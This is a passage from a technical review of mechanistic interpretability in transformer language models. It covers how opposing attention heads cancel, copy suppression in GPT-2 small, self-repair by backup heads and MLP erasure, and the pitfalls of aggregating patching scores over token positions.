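IOI in GPT-2 small is one task in a small, old model. Wang and colleagues also took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium. Again, only a few heads directly influence the logits, but some of these heads attend to neither name.

Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, report layer and head effects side by side in Gemma-2-9B-it, an open model with nine billion parameters. In their task, the model chooses 1, 2 or 3 to maximise points, and the prompt attaches pleasure to choosing 2 or pain to choosing 3. The metric is the logit of "2" minus the logit of "3", which starts at 1.25. They calculated the direction in which the model's average activations differ between pleasure and pain prompts, and ablated a component by removing only the part of its output along that direction. In a separate "swap" test, they overwrote the component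 with its average activation for pleasure or for pain. For attention layer 14 at the final token, they found:

| Component | Change in the metric after ablation | Metric for pleasure minus metric for pain after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output as one vector | 0 | 0.063 |
| Head 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Head 2 | +0.063 | 0.063 |
| Head 3 | 0 | 0.063 |
| Heads 0–2 together | +0.063 | not reported |
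| Heads 1–3 together | not reported | 0 |
| All 16 heads together | −0.063 | 0.188 |

The ablation results are consistent with cancellation. Treated as one vector, the layer shows no effect, but head 2 contributes negatively and all the heads together contribute positively. In the swap test, heads 2 and 3 each have an effect alone, but a group containing both has none.

These differences are probably too small to mean anything. Every value of the metric in this comparison is a multiple of 1/16 (0.0625), allowing for rounding to three decimals. We would expect this spacing if the model ran in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common for large models. The format keeps eight significant binary digits, so numbers between 8 and 16 come in steps of 1/16. If the two digit logits lie in that range, the smallest change the experiment could detect is 1/16, which rounds to 0.063.

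Rounding could even have reversed the sign. Each logit can be off by half a step, so the difference between two logits can be off by a full step, and a change in that difference can be off by two steps. A reported change of +0.0625 is compatible with a true change anywhere from −0.0625 to +0.1875. Averaging over many varied prompts would normally reduce this error, but in Bianco and Shiller's related test at layer 15, the mean, minimum and maximum were identical, so averaging did not improve the resolution.

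An attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so replacing all 16 heads with their averages should have about the same effect as replacing the whole output with its average, apart from any normalisation of the sum. In the swap results, however, replacing the heads gave 0.188 and replacing the whole output gave 0.063. Since these two nearly identical interventions differ by 0.125, a difference of 0.063 between a head and its layer is weak evidence of cancellation.

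The null result for the whole vector also applies only to the pain–pleasure direction, because the ablation left everything else unchanged. Bianco and Shiller could still move the metric by +2.00 or −2.19 by adding large multiples of that direction to the same attention output. This shows that large changes to the layer's output can influence the choice, but not that its heads oppose each other in normal use. Testing that would require ablating the full output of the layer and of each of its 16 heads, with the logits computed in 32-bit precision.

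## Why do models contain heads that push against the right answer?

Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small lowers the right name's score on IOI for a systematic reason, whereas the coin-toss baseline for the retained share treats the sign of each head's effect as random. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied the head on OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of the web text that GPT-2 learned from. They found that there it mainly lowers the score of a word that earlier layers predict and that already appears in the text. On IOI, the right name is such a word, so the head lowers its score.

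### How copy suppression works

Take the text "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war".

1. Components in earlier layers predict "love", because it has already appeared. When the residual stream at "and" reaches layer 10, it contains a vector that would raise the logit of "love".
2. Head 10.7 computes its query from that stream. The query matches the key at the earlier "love", so the head attends there.
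3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love". Every other word, including "war", gains probability.

On IOI, the prediction comes from the name movers in layer 9, and McDougall and colleagues checked that head 10.7's attention depends on that prediction. They replaced what the negative heads receive from the name movers with values from sentences containing three unrelated names. Head 10.7 then attended to the right name only 0.08 more than to the repeated name, and head 11.10 only 0.0006 more. Adding more of name mover 9.9's output to the negative heads' queries increased their attention to the right name.

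The suppression therefore gets stronger as the prediction gets stronger. In a unit that covers layers 9 and 10, a larger positive effect from the name movers tends to lead to a larger negative effect from head 10.7. This relationship is weaker within layer 10, because 10.7 doesn't receive the output of name mover 10.0.

The mechanism also suggests why each negative head does more harm on IOI when the other is absent. Once 10.7 has lowered a prediction, less of it remains for 11.10 to respond to. (This kind of adjustment accounts for 39% of the self-repair that McDougall and colleagues measured on IOI, meaning the part of a loss that later components make good.)

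### How much of the head this explains

Two of the tests use only the model's weights. To test the head's output, McDougall and colleagues took each token in GPT-2 small's vocabulary and computed what the head writes when it attends to that token alone. Wang and colleagues had done much the same for names. For 84.70% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten that the head suppressed most. In real text, when the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.24% of the time.

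One test of the head's attention used the vector that predicts a given token as the query and compared it with the keys of all the tokens in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of tokens, the strongest match was the predicted token itself. The match was much weaker when the query was the representation of the current token, which suggests that the head does more than match identical tokens. This check was needed because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to predict them, so a head that simply matched identical tokens might have passed the first test.

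These inputs are cleaner than the ones the head receives in practice. On the examples where head 10.7 helps most, McDougall and colleagues kept only the idealised part of the real keys, and attention to the most important tokens fell by a median of 0.09. The average attention to those tokens was only 0.21, so the real keys must contain something else that the head uses.

They then removed everything from the head except copy suppression. From each token's contribution to the output, they kept only the part that lowers that same token's logit. They also kept only the contributions of the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with averages. They compared the resulting predictions with the intact model's using KL divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions that is zero when they agree:

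share explained = 1 − (divergence with only copy suppression kept) / (divergence with the head's whole direct effect ablated)

Restricting both the output and the attention gave 76.9%. Restricting only the output gave 81.1%, and restricting only the attention gave 95.2%. In the 1% of cases where ablating the head changes the predictions most, copy suppression explained 88.1%.

Copy suppression is clearly the main role of head 10.7, but the 76.9% figure depends on the test. The share is 82% when measured by the average change in loss, but 45% when measured by the average absolute change. The two restrictions also preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, so a high score alone does not show copy suppression, although 10.7 scored highest. A stricter version, which computed the head's attention only from the predictions in the residual stream, preserved 25%. That rose to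 61% when McDougall and colleagues included related word forms and fitted a scale and an offset for each token.

### Why lowering the right answer can lower the loss

Training reduces a model's loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over a large amount of text. Suppressing the copied name always raises the loss on IOI sentences, because that name is always right, but in ordinary text a copied word is often wrong. In one of McDougall and colleagues' examples, "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the model favours a second "Adobe", but the text continues with "passwords".

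Suppose earlier layers give a copied word a probability of 0.90 and a head lowers its logit by 1. The word's probability falls to 0.77, and the probability of every other word rises by a factor of 2.3. The loss rises by 0.16 if the copied word is right and falls by 0.84 if it is wrong. The head therefore lowers the average loss if the copied word is wrong more than 16% of the time, whereas a probability of 0.90 implies that it is wrong 10% of the time.

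Heads that push against the right answer also increase the loss on IOI by less than the logit difference suggests. If we consider only the two names, raising the logit difference from 3.5 to 4.5 would reduce the loss by about 0.02. Training is unlikely to remove a head that increases the loss so little on sentences like these and reduces it much more elsewhere.

Half of head 10.7's reduction in loss comes from the 5% of tokens where it has the greatest effect. McDougall and colleagues sampled cases from this group, and 80% met their criteria for copy suppression. Across all tokens, the head increases loss almost as often as it reduces it.

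Heads other than negative heads also help on some tokens and hurt on others. Almost all the heads in layers 9 to 11 have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of tokens. Heads 8.10 and 9.5 do harm on most tokens, although their average effect is beneficial. So whether a head helps or hurts depends on the task as much as on the head, and two heads that cancel on one kind of sentence may reinforce each other on another.

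### Three accounts of how such heads form

Knowing that a head lowers the finished model's loss doesn't tell us how the head arose. McDougall and colleagues propose three theories, which they call speculative.

Some of these heads may form because they limit overconfidence. When a model already gives a word a probability near 1, raising it further barely reduces the loss if the word is right and increases it a lot if the word is wrong. A head that limits such predictions would therefore reduce the loss. In GPT-2 small, most heads concentrate probability on fewer tokens, but the negative heads 10.7, 11.10 and 8.10 spread it out. McDougall and colleagues also compared the model's probabilities with how often it was right, and found that 10.7 reduces overconfidence while most heads increase it. They add that removing 10.7 makes the model underconfident, which conflicts with this finding, since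 removing a head that reduces overconfidence should leave more of it. Still, any head that suppresses confident wrong copies would show this pattern, regardless of why it first formed.

A much smaller model complicates the theory. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a transformer with one attention layer, two heads and no MLP to sort lists of ten numbers. When the numbers in each list were close together, one head learned to copy the numbers it attended to and the other learned to suppress them. The two heads share a layer, so the suppressing head can't read the copying head's prediction and correct it. Ablating the suppressing head left accuracy unchanged, increased the loss slightly and made the predictions less confident. This head could make the model more confident if it lowered the scores of the runner-up numbers more than the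 score of the right one.

Urdshals and Urdshals propose that copy suppression adjusts confidence in whichever direction helps, lowering it when accuracy is low and raising it when accuracy is high. That fits both models, but a theory that allows either direction is harder to refute. They show more clearly that the training data determined whether the two heads opposed each other at all. Among training lists with similar average gaps between neighbouring numbers, one head was nearly switched off when the gaps varied least. With more variation the two heads opposed each other, and with still more they divided the range of numbers between them.

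**Naive copying.** A word that has appeared once in a text is more likely to appear again. A model could learn early in training to copy such words too readily, and a suppressing head could form later to correct this. If so, copying should appear before suppression, and McDougall and colleagues suggested testing this on models saved during training.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, did so for IOI in three sizes of Pythia. Early in training, all three preferred the repeated name to the right one. The 160-million-parameter model chose correctly on only 32% of prompts at its worst point, step 2,000. Replacing the outputs of a set of heads with their average outputs on prompts without a repeated name raised its logit difference by 0.80. When Dahiya and Blondin changed which name these heads read at the first mention, the heads' support moved to the new name, so the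 heads were copying the name they read.

Next, they found the head that most suppresses the repeated name at the end of training and traced it back through training. They also copied only that head's final weights into the early model.

| Model | Attention to the repeated name, worst point → end | Direct push on its logit, worst point → end | Logit difference at the worst point, before → after transplant | Share of the eventual improvement |
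|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.009 → 0.934 | −0.03 → −6.22 | −0.75 → +0.85 | 35% |
| Pythia 410M | 0.062 → 0.336 | −0.01 → −2.10 | −0.70 → +1.88 | 68% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.014 → 0.527 | −0.03 → −7.27 | −0.54 → +0.98 | 41% |

The copying was already harmful while the suppressing head did almost nothing, and two GPT-2 training runs released by Stanford researchers show a similar order. Both the naive-copying theory and the overconfidence theory predict this order, since a model can't be overconfident about copied words before it copies. Dahiya and Blondin leave open why copying develops first.

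Unlike head 10.7, the Pythia heads suppress the repeated name, which is the wrong answer, so they contribute positively on IOI. A head that suppresses names can therefore help or hurt on the same task, depending on which name it suppresses.

The same experiments show how a null result can arise during training. Replacing the residual stream at the second mention of the name raised the 160M model's logit difference by 0.95 at step 2,000 and lowered it by 4.12 at the end of training. If the effect changes gradually, it passes through zero in between. A researcher who patched that position at that point would measure no effect, even though the model might depend on it in both helpful and harmful ways.

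**Tied embeddings.** GPT-2 has tied embeddings, meaning it uses one matrix for both input and output. A token's own vector therefore raises that token's logit, which amounts to predicting that the current word will repeat. Negative heads could form to remove this prediction. The strongest negative heads McDougall and colleagues found are in GPT-2 small and the Stanford GPT models, which all have tied embeddings. They also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia, which has separate matrices, so tied embeddings aren't necessary for the behaviour, though they may strengthen it.

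McDougall and colleagues conclude that all three theories are compatible with which tokens the head fails to suppress. Many of these tokens are function words such as "of", "the" and "their". Seeing "the" once doesn't make it more likely later, so the head has no naive copying to correct. The other two theories fit because function words tend to have shorter output vectors in GPT-2 small, which would make both overconfident predictions of them and accidental repetition less of a problem.

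### How common are such heads?

These studies have tested head 10.7 more broadly than any other head. McDougall and colleagues repeated the attention test on every head of GPT-2 medium, and the two heads that stood out were among the three most negative on IOI. They say they have no mechanistic understanding of copy suppression in larger models.

On repeated random strings, the negative heads of GPT-2 small lower the logit of the correct next token. They therefore act as anti-induction heads, a type that Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. In a text of the form A B … A, an induction head attends to B and raises its logit, whereas an anti-induction head lowers it. McDougall and colleagues scored heads from several model families for anti-induction on repeated random tokens and for copy suppression on IOI. The two scores were strongly correlated among heads that scored positively on both,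 and head 10.7 had the highest of each in GPT-2 small. The correlation suggests a general behaviour, although leaving out heads that scored positively on only one test may exaggerate it. They also cite Heimersheim and Janiak's 2023 circuit for completing Python docstrings, another narrow task, but report no measurement of copy suppression in it.

*Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) finds a looser kind of suppression in questions with several right answers, such as a request to list cities in a country. When the model attends to the answers it has already given, the attention output lowers their logits and raises those of new answers. This suppression is useful because it prevents repetition. Heads that promote answers more often also tend to suppress them more often, so promotion and suppression may oppose each other within a single head as well as between heads.

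*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) examines the output of middle attention layers when a prompt contains a negation. For example, when the positive answer is "Europe", these layers suppress tokens such as "Europeans" and "european". In annotations by a language model, over 30% of examples showed suppression of tokens related to the positive answer, and promotion of the negated concept was more common. These are net results for whole attention modules, so some heads inside them may have the opposite effect.

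Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, come closer to examining single heads in more recent language models. They gave Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters several worked examples of an unknown arithmetic operation, one of them wrong. For each head, they measured how much the wrong example reduced the head's direct support for the right operation over the wrong one. The heads with the largest drops were mostly in late layers, and in Qwen3-4B, half of the top 20 heads also ranked in the top 20 on a second task about invented words.

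Masking five to ten of these heads improved performance by 8% to 10% in the smallest model, but by only 1% to 4% in the other three. Four of the nine gains in those three models were smaller than their margins of error. Masking random heads made performance worse, which suggests that the selected heads differ from random ones. But the selection score measures a drop in support, so a head can rank high while still favouring the right answer. The experiments also don't show that the heads suppress words that earlier layers predict.

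A head can also have a negative effect without suppressing the right answer. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts values in tables. On an artificial task with 50 input features, denoising head 0 in layer 5 recovered 13.2% of the difference between the corrupted and clean predictions. Denoising head 1 in layer 17 and head 2 in layer 13 gave −25.5% and −18.5%. The three heads are in different layers, so their effects don't cancel inside one layer. Gupta and colleagues think that by layers 13 and 17 the corrupted run has moved so far from the clean one that inserting a clean activation disrupts it. Noising the same heads in a clean run would help check this, because noising a head that opposes the right prediction should improve the prediction.

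The largest-scale evidence about how heads behave on broad text comes from *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of individual heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. One head that earlier work had linked to measuring line width also connects the two parts of years such as 1776 and the pieces of long words. Another, which earlier work had linked to multiple-choice questions, helps the model repeat relevant content of many kinds, and none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues conclude that a head's behaviour on broad text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests, so a head that hurts performance on one task may not be negative in general.

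They also describe a head with "same-set suppression", but the term refers to where the head attends. When a sentence listed five cities as belonging to one country and one of them was foreign, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the others 98% of the time. This does not show that the head lowers the logit of any city. Luger and colleagues don't report how many heads in the model lower the logits of the words they attend to, so we can't tell from their study whether heads like 10.7 are common in large commercial models, let alone in those released since.

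## How does self-repair make an important group of heads look unimportant?

The three name mover heads of GPT-2 small copy the correct name into the prediction on the IOI task. Yet when Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, or about 0.2 from 3.56. A researcher who had patched the three heads only as a group could have concluded that they had little to do with the task.

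Path patching shows that all three heads in this group push towards the right name, so their effects don't cancel. The score holds up after the knockout because heads outside the group change their output. Wang and colleagues repeated their path patching on the model with these heads knocked out and identified the eight heads with the strongest direct influence on the logit difference, which they call backup name movers. These include the four in layer 10. Before the knockout, four of the eight already behave much like name movers, while the others copy both names or only the repeated one.

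Cancellation and self-repair can therefore both give a null result. Cancellation does so when members of the unit have opposite effects in the normal run. Self-repair can do so even when all the members have effects of the same sign, but only because the intervention changes what later components do.

The repair was less complete in Wang and colleagues' isolated circuit, where they had already ablated every head outside the 26. Removing the three name movers there lowered the score to 2.11, a fall of 19% or 32%, depending on which of the two figures for the complete circuit is right. Some of the repair in the full model may therefore come from heads outside the circuit.

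### Adding up the loss and the repair

Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the change in the right token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. They replace the head's output with its output on unrelated text, which usually has almost no direct effect on the right token. The head therefore loses roughly its whole direct effect, and

change in logit ≈ −direct effect + self-repair

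The same accounting applies to the logit difference. In the invented example below, noising the name movers removes a direct effect of 2.5, but the logit difference falls by only 0.2.

| Source of the logit difference | Clean run | Name movers noised | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | +2.5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Backup heads | +0.3 | +1.5 | +1.2 |
| Negative heads | −1.8 | −0.7 | +1.1 |
| Everything else | +2.5 | +2.5 | 0 |
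| Total | 3.5 | 3.3 | −0.2 |

Self-repair is 2.3, of which the backup heads supply 1.2 and the negative heads 1.1.

The formula gives a negative number when later components make up for the removal of a harmful head. Head 11.10 does this for head 10.7, the other negative head. McDougall and colleagues removed 10.7's output from the input of later components but left its direct effect in place. Head 11.10 then suppressed words that 10.7 had already suppressed, and the loss rose. When they let 11.10 receive 10.7's output as usual, the loss rose only about half as much.

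For a helpful head, a negative number instead means that later components depended on its output and perform worse without it, which Rushing and Nanda call breakage. Repair and breakage can happen together, so the self-repair figure is itself the net of the two.

Repair can also reverse the sign of a head's measured effect. This probably explains the negative contribution of name mover 9.6 under ordinary noising and some of the near-cancellation among the four circuit heads of layer 9. A low retained share calculated from total effects therefore does not show that the heads themselves push in opposite directions.

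### Negative heads and backup heads

McDougall and colleagues measured which heads are responsible for the repair on IOI. They ablated name movers and compared each later head's direct contribution to the logit difference before (x) and after (y). A head's share of the repair is

(y − x) / (sum of y − x over all later heads)

The 39% for copy suppression is the combined share of the two negative heads. The text describes ablating all three name movers, but the caption of the corresponding plot mentions only those in layer 9. The denominator is a net sum, so any heads that changed in the harmful direction make it smaller and every helpful share larger.

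Without the name movers, the negative heads have a weaker prediction to suppress, so they lower the right name's logit less. This kind of repair is limited, because a head that has stopped suppressing can't raise the logit further by suppressing less. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) shows this limit in Pythia-410M, where the experimenters removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, one at a time. As they removed more heads, the net backup response grew while copy suppression weakened, until almost none remained by the tenth.

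Backup heads respond the other way. McDougall and colleagues combined a name mover's output weights with the weights that determine where later heads attend. When a name mover copies a name, the backup heads attend to that name less. Removing the name mover makes them attend to the name more, and because they copy what they attend to, they raise the name's logit.

It is less clear what the backup heads detect. When McDougall and colleagues edited the later heads' queries to remove the part of the name movers' output that raises the right name's logit, most backup heads hardly changed, so the signal must lie mainly in some other part of the output. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, selected backup heads increased their direct contribution after a full ablation of the retrieval heads. They showed almost no change, or a slight decrease, when the experimenters removed the retrieval heads' output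 only from the inputs of selected later heads. Copy-suppression heads did respond to this narrower removal. The backup response may therefore depend on a longer route through other components.

Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, taught GPT-2 small to keep backup heads. Rushing and Nanda suggest a different explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer refines a draft of the final prediction held in the residual stream. Several heads could then copy the name, and the first to do so would also leave a signal that the name has been copied. Ablating that head would remove the signal, so a later head would copy the name instead. Rushing and Nanda present this as speculation, but it fits the finding that backup heads attend less to names that a name mover has already copied.

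### The Hydra effect

Self-repair also occurs when researchers ablate whole layers. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner plays. They measured each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer. They then replaced the layer's output with its output on 15 other prompts and measured the total effect.

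For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation also deprives later layers of information. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while the contributions of the other attention layers barely changed. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

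The MLP layers also contributed to the repair. In the intact model, many late MLPs lower the logit of the top answer, an effect McGrath and colleagues call erasure. They lowered it less once the attention layer that promoted the answer was ablated. For ablations at the middle layers, where repair was strongest, stronger attention and weaker erasure together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention accounted for most of the repair after early ablations, but the MLPs accounted for nearly all of it after an ablation at layer 23 of 32.

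The study also reports that the response explains 92% of the variance at layer 23. This means that the sizes of the lost direct effect and the response were closely related across prompts, not that the response made up for 92% of the loss. The slope of that relation was below 1 at every layer past 13, so the ablations still lowered the answer's logit on average.

This model was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, although dropout could still have encouraged it in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break a component by accident, which would favor a model that still works without that component.

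The experiment treats each layer as one unit, so it can't show whether heads inside a layer have opposing effects. But measuring both direct and total effects helps identify repair, because the repaired layers had large direct effects, whereas a layer whose heads' direct effects cancel has a small one.

### Single heads on general text

Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair occurs only on narrow prompts or when a whole layer is removed. They ablated single heads in seven models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-7B, on samples of general text (a million tokens for most of the models). For each head, they averaged the results over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers of all seven models showed repair.

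Self-repair varies widely around these averages. For the same head, it can be close to zero on one token and exceed the head's direct effect on another, so that ablating the head improves the prediction. Some heads show no clear relation between their direct effect and the change in the logit after ablation. Head 20.14 in Pythia-410M is one of them, and its direct effects are substantial, which suggests that later components may repair it almost completely. Ablating single heads gave results as irregular as those in earlier work, although Rushing and Nanda had suspected that the earlier irregularity came from removing entire layers. They doubt that self-repair has one clear mechanism or follows simple rules.

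Some self-repair needs no later head or MLP. In Pythia-160M, attention and MLP run in parallel, so a head in the last layer has nothing after it except the final normalisation. Ablating such a head still produced repair, because the normalisation scale usually shrank. For one last-layer head, the scale shrank on 91% of the selected tokens when the head's output was replaced with output from other text, on 99% with mean ablation and on all of them with zero ablation.

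In their summary, Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this rescaling, but the 30% they measured is a share of the head's direct effect. The two shares are equal only if the repair is complete. If a head has a direct effect of 1.0 and later changes restore 0.6, a rescaling worth 0.3 is 30% of the direct effect but half of the repair. They also limited each token's share to between 0 and 100%, so tokens where rescaling made the loss worse count as zero.

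Rushing and Nanda also traced MLP erasure to individual neurons. When they ablated head 30.8 of Llama-7B, they found that on over 40% of the selected tokens, the neuron that contributed most to the repair made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect, although the layer has 11,008 neurons. The neurons responsible vary with the text. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that repaired most on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the final layer also make small changes that largely cancel each other. The repair measured for a whole MLP layer may therefore be the net result of opposite changes inside it.

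Training can change how much repair a model does. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) trained GPT-2 small further on 6,360 IOI sentences. The logit difference rose to 11.56 after three passes through the data and to 26.83 after a hundred. The negative heads grew stronger, even though they work against the answer that training rewarded. Backup head 10.10 turned into a name mover, and its direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8.

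The self-repair of name mover 9.9 grew steadily with this training until it went through what Chhabra and colleagues call a phase shift. They describe the result as an initial investigation, and it covers one head. They measured repair in logits rather than as a share of the head's direct effect. Since the model's whole score grew more than sevenfold, repair could have grown just as much without offsetting a larger share of that effect.

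### Opposition that exists before the ablation

Erasing MLPs and negative heads complicate the distinction between cancellation and self-repair. In the normal run, the MLPs already oppose the attention layers and the negative heads already oppose the name movers, so an ablation only weakens that opposition. McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference between an eraser and a backup with a component that adds u to the output and a later component that responds to it. An eraser subtracts whatever the first component adds, so the output is 0 with or without the ablation. A backup adds nothing in the normal run and adds u when the first component is ablated, so the output is u both times. The ablation has no total effect in either case.

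Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that all self-repair is a release of existing opposition. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the answer. They moved these neurons' activations in steps between their values for a true statement and for a matching false one. Each step is a dose, which is +1 at the normal value, 0 halfway and −1 at the opposite value. At each dose, they measured the contribution of various later units to the right answer.

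For 68 of the 81 later units, the contribution followed roughly a straight line:

contribution = constant + slope × dose

The slope was negative for 52 of them, and Ahmad and colleagues call these heads counterweights. Lines fitted at doses +1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at +½ and −½ fairly well. On IOI in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed such a line, and all seven were counterweights.

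A steady response is evidence against a switch that turns on only after serious damage. But a negative slope doesn't show that a component opposes the answer in the normal run, as two invented heads illustrate:

| Head | Contribution at any dose | Normal run (dose +1) | Signal removed (dose 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative head | −0.5 × dose | −0.5 | 0 |
| Backup head | 0.5 − 0.5 × dose | 0 | +0.5 |

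The negative head and the backup head are both counterweights and both repair 0.5, but only the negative head lowers the score before the ablation. Ahmad and colleagues found that some units did nothing in the normal run but responded to changes in the core neurons. The difference between the two heads still matters when adding up the effects inside a unit, because only the negative head adds an existing negative effect to the sum.

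Their account suggests a source of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found. Zero, mean and resample ablation each set an activation regardless of how much it normally differs between two contrasting prompts. The same ablation can therefore be a small change on one prompt and a very large one on another, which would produce different amounts of repair.

Ahmad and colleagues also found that renormalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's larger figure. Removing a neuron's signal shortens the residual stream, but swapping it for its opposite may not. A change of scale also affects a difference between logits less than it affects a single logit.

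### Widening the unit

Patching the repairing heads together with the group stops their repair, because they can no longer respond. But their own contributions in the normal run now count towards the unit's effect. Using the numbers from the invented example, and assuming that backup and negative heads respond only to the name movers:

| Heads noised together | Sum of their direct effects in the clean run | Repair by heads outside the unit | Fall in the logit difference |
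|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 2.5 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Name movers and backup heads | 2.8 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Name movers and negative heads | 0.7 | 1.2 | −0.5 |
| All three groups | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Adding the backup heads to the unit reveals most of the hidden effect, because they contribute little in the normal run and repair a lot after a knockout. Adding the negative heads instead makes the unit look harmful, because knocking them out prevents 1.1 of repair but also removes 1.8 of suppression, and the backup heads still respond. With all three groups in the unit, ordinary cancellation replaces self-repair. No repair remains, but the negative heads offset much of the help from the other two groups, leaving an effect of 1.0 out of 4.6, a retained share of 22%.

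In a real model, the groups would also affect each other. For example, if the backup heads copy the name after a knockout, the negative heads again have something to suppress.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports evidence that a unit may need to include more than the few strongest heads. It tested how well models predict a block of random tokens the second time it appears, which induction heads help with. Mean-ablating the five strongest induction heads destroyed only 3.6% of the benefit of repetition in GPT-2 large and 4.7% in GPT-2 medium, compared with up to 63.7% in other models. In Pythia-2.8B, ablating the whole community of heads that the study grouped with the induction heads destroyed 97.1%.

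That community contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads. Ablating an equally large set drawn from the remaining heads destroyed only 2.9%, which suggests that the community's effect isn't due only to its size. But ablating a comparison set matched by layer destroyed 90.5%, and half of that set's heads belonged to the community, so the ablation doesn't identify which of the 443 are necessary. A small effect from ablating five heads also doesn't prove self-repair, because the other heads may have been doing the same job all along, without changing their behavior after the ablation.

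### Holding later components fixed

Holding later components fixed separates the two causes more directly than widening the unit. A researcher saves the activations from a clean run, noises the unit, and resets the final normalisation scale and the output of every later head and MLP to their clean values. The resulting change in the logit difference is the unit's direct effect. In the invented example, the fall in the logit difference for the three name movers grows from 0.2 to 2.5. The fall stays at 0.1 for a layer whose heads have direct effects of +1.2, +0.3 and −1.4 and cause no later response.

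| Ordinary noising | Later components held fixed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Large | Later components compensate, by repair or by reduced erasure |
| Near zero | Near zero | The members' direct effects are absent or cancel |
| Large | Near zero | The unit works through later components |

How much self-repair affects a measurement depends on which components the researcher holds fixed. Wang and colleagues' path patching freezes the other attention heads but recomputes the MLPs, so backup heads can't respond but MLPs that perform erasure still can. McGrath and colleagues define a direct effect with everything else kept at its normal value. Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing the normalisation during an ablation, or patching individual paths instead of whole components.

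A near-zero result with later components held fixed is hard to interpret for early or middle layers. The four heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name work by changing where the name movers attend, so freezing the name movers would hide their effect. The researcher needs to measure such heads' effect on the name movers' queries while preventing other routes from compensating. A unit can also have direct and indirect effects that partly offset each other, and holding later components fixed measures only the direct effect.

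A large effect measured with later components frozen is ambiguous when one of those components normally erases part of the head's output. Suppose an attention head adds 1.0 to the logit difference and a later MLP normally removes 0.7 of it. Ordinary noising of the head lowers the logit difference by 0.3. With the MLP frozen, noising lowers it by 1.0, because the MLP still subtracts its usual 0.7 although the head's output is gone. The 1.0 is a correct measure of what the head writes, but only 0.3 of that reached the end of the model in the normal run.

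Freezing one group at a time shows where the compensation comes from. If only the backup heads are frozen in the example, noising the name movers lowers the score by 1.4, because the negative heads still compensate for 1.1. If only the negative heads are frozen, the score falls by 1.3. In the clean run, an eraser or a negative head already has a negative direct effect, while a pure backup has a direct effect near zero, so these effects show which kind of compensation each group provides.

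## Do effects also cancel across token positions?

A unit can be coarse because it covers many token positions, even if it contains only one component. Automatic circuit discovery usually uses such units. In this method, a program searches a model for a circuit, which is a small set of components and connections that can do the task without the rest of the model. A connection, or edge, runs from one component to a later one that reads its output. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, counting the token embeddings as the first component, the logits as the last, and each head's query, key and value inputs separately.

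### One score for the whole text

Patching that many connections one at a time takes a run of the model for each. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate called edge attribution patching (EAP), which needs only a few runs in total. For a connection from component u to component v at one position, the estimate is

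score = (corrupted output of u − clean output of u) · (gradient of the metric at v's input)

The gradient gives the rate at which the metric changes as v's input changes. A connection that helps the right answer gets a negative score, because the score estimates the change in the metric after noising. (A contribution, as defined earlier, has the opposite sign.)

This calculation produces a separate score at every position of every prompt. According to *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), researchers typically sum the scores over positions and then average over prompts. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) also describe it as standard practice to make one decision per connection and apply it at all positions. Combining positions is convenient because prompts differ in length, so the seventh token of one may have nothing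 in common with the seventh token of another.

The sum can hide a connection that matters a great deal. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, illustrate this with invented scores for three connections at two positions:

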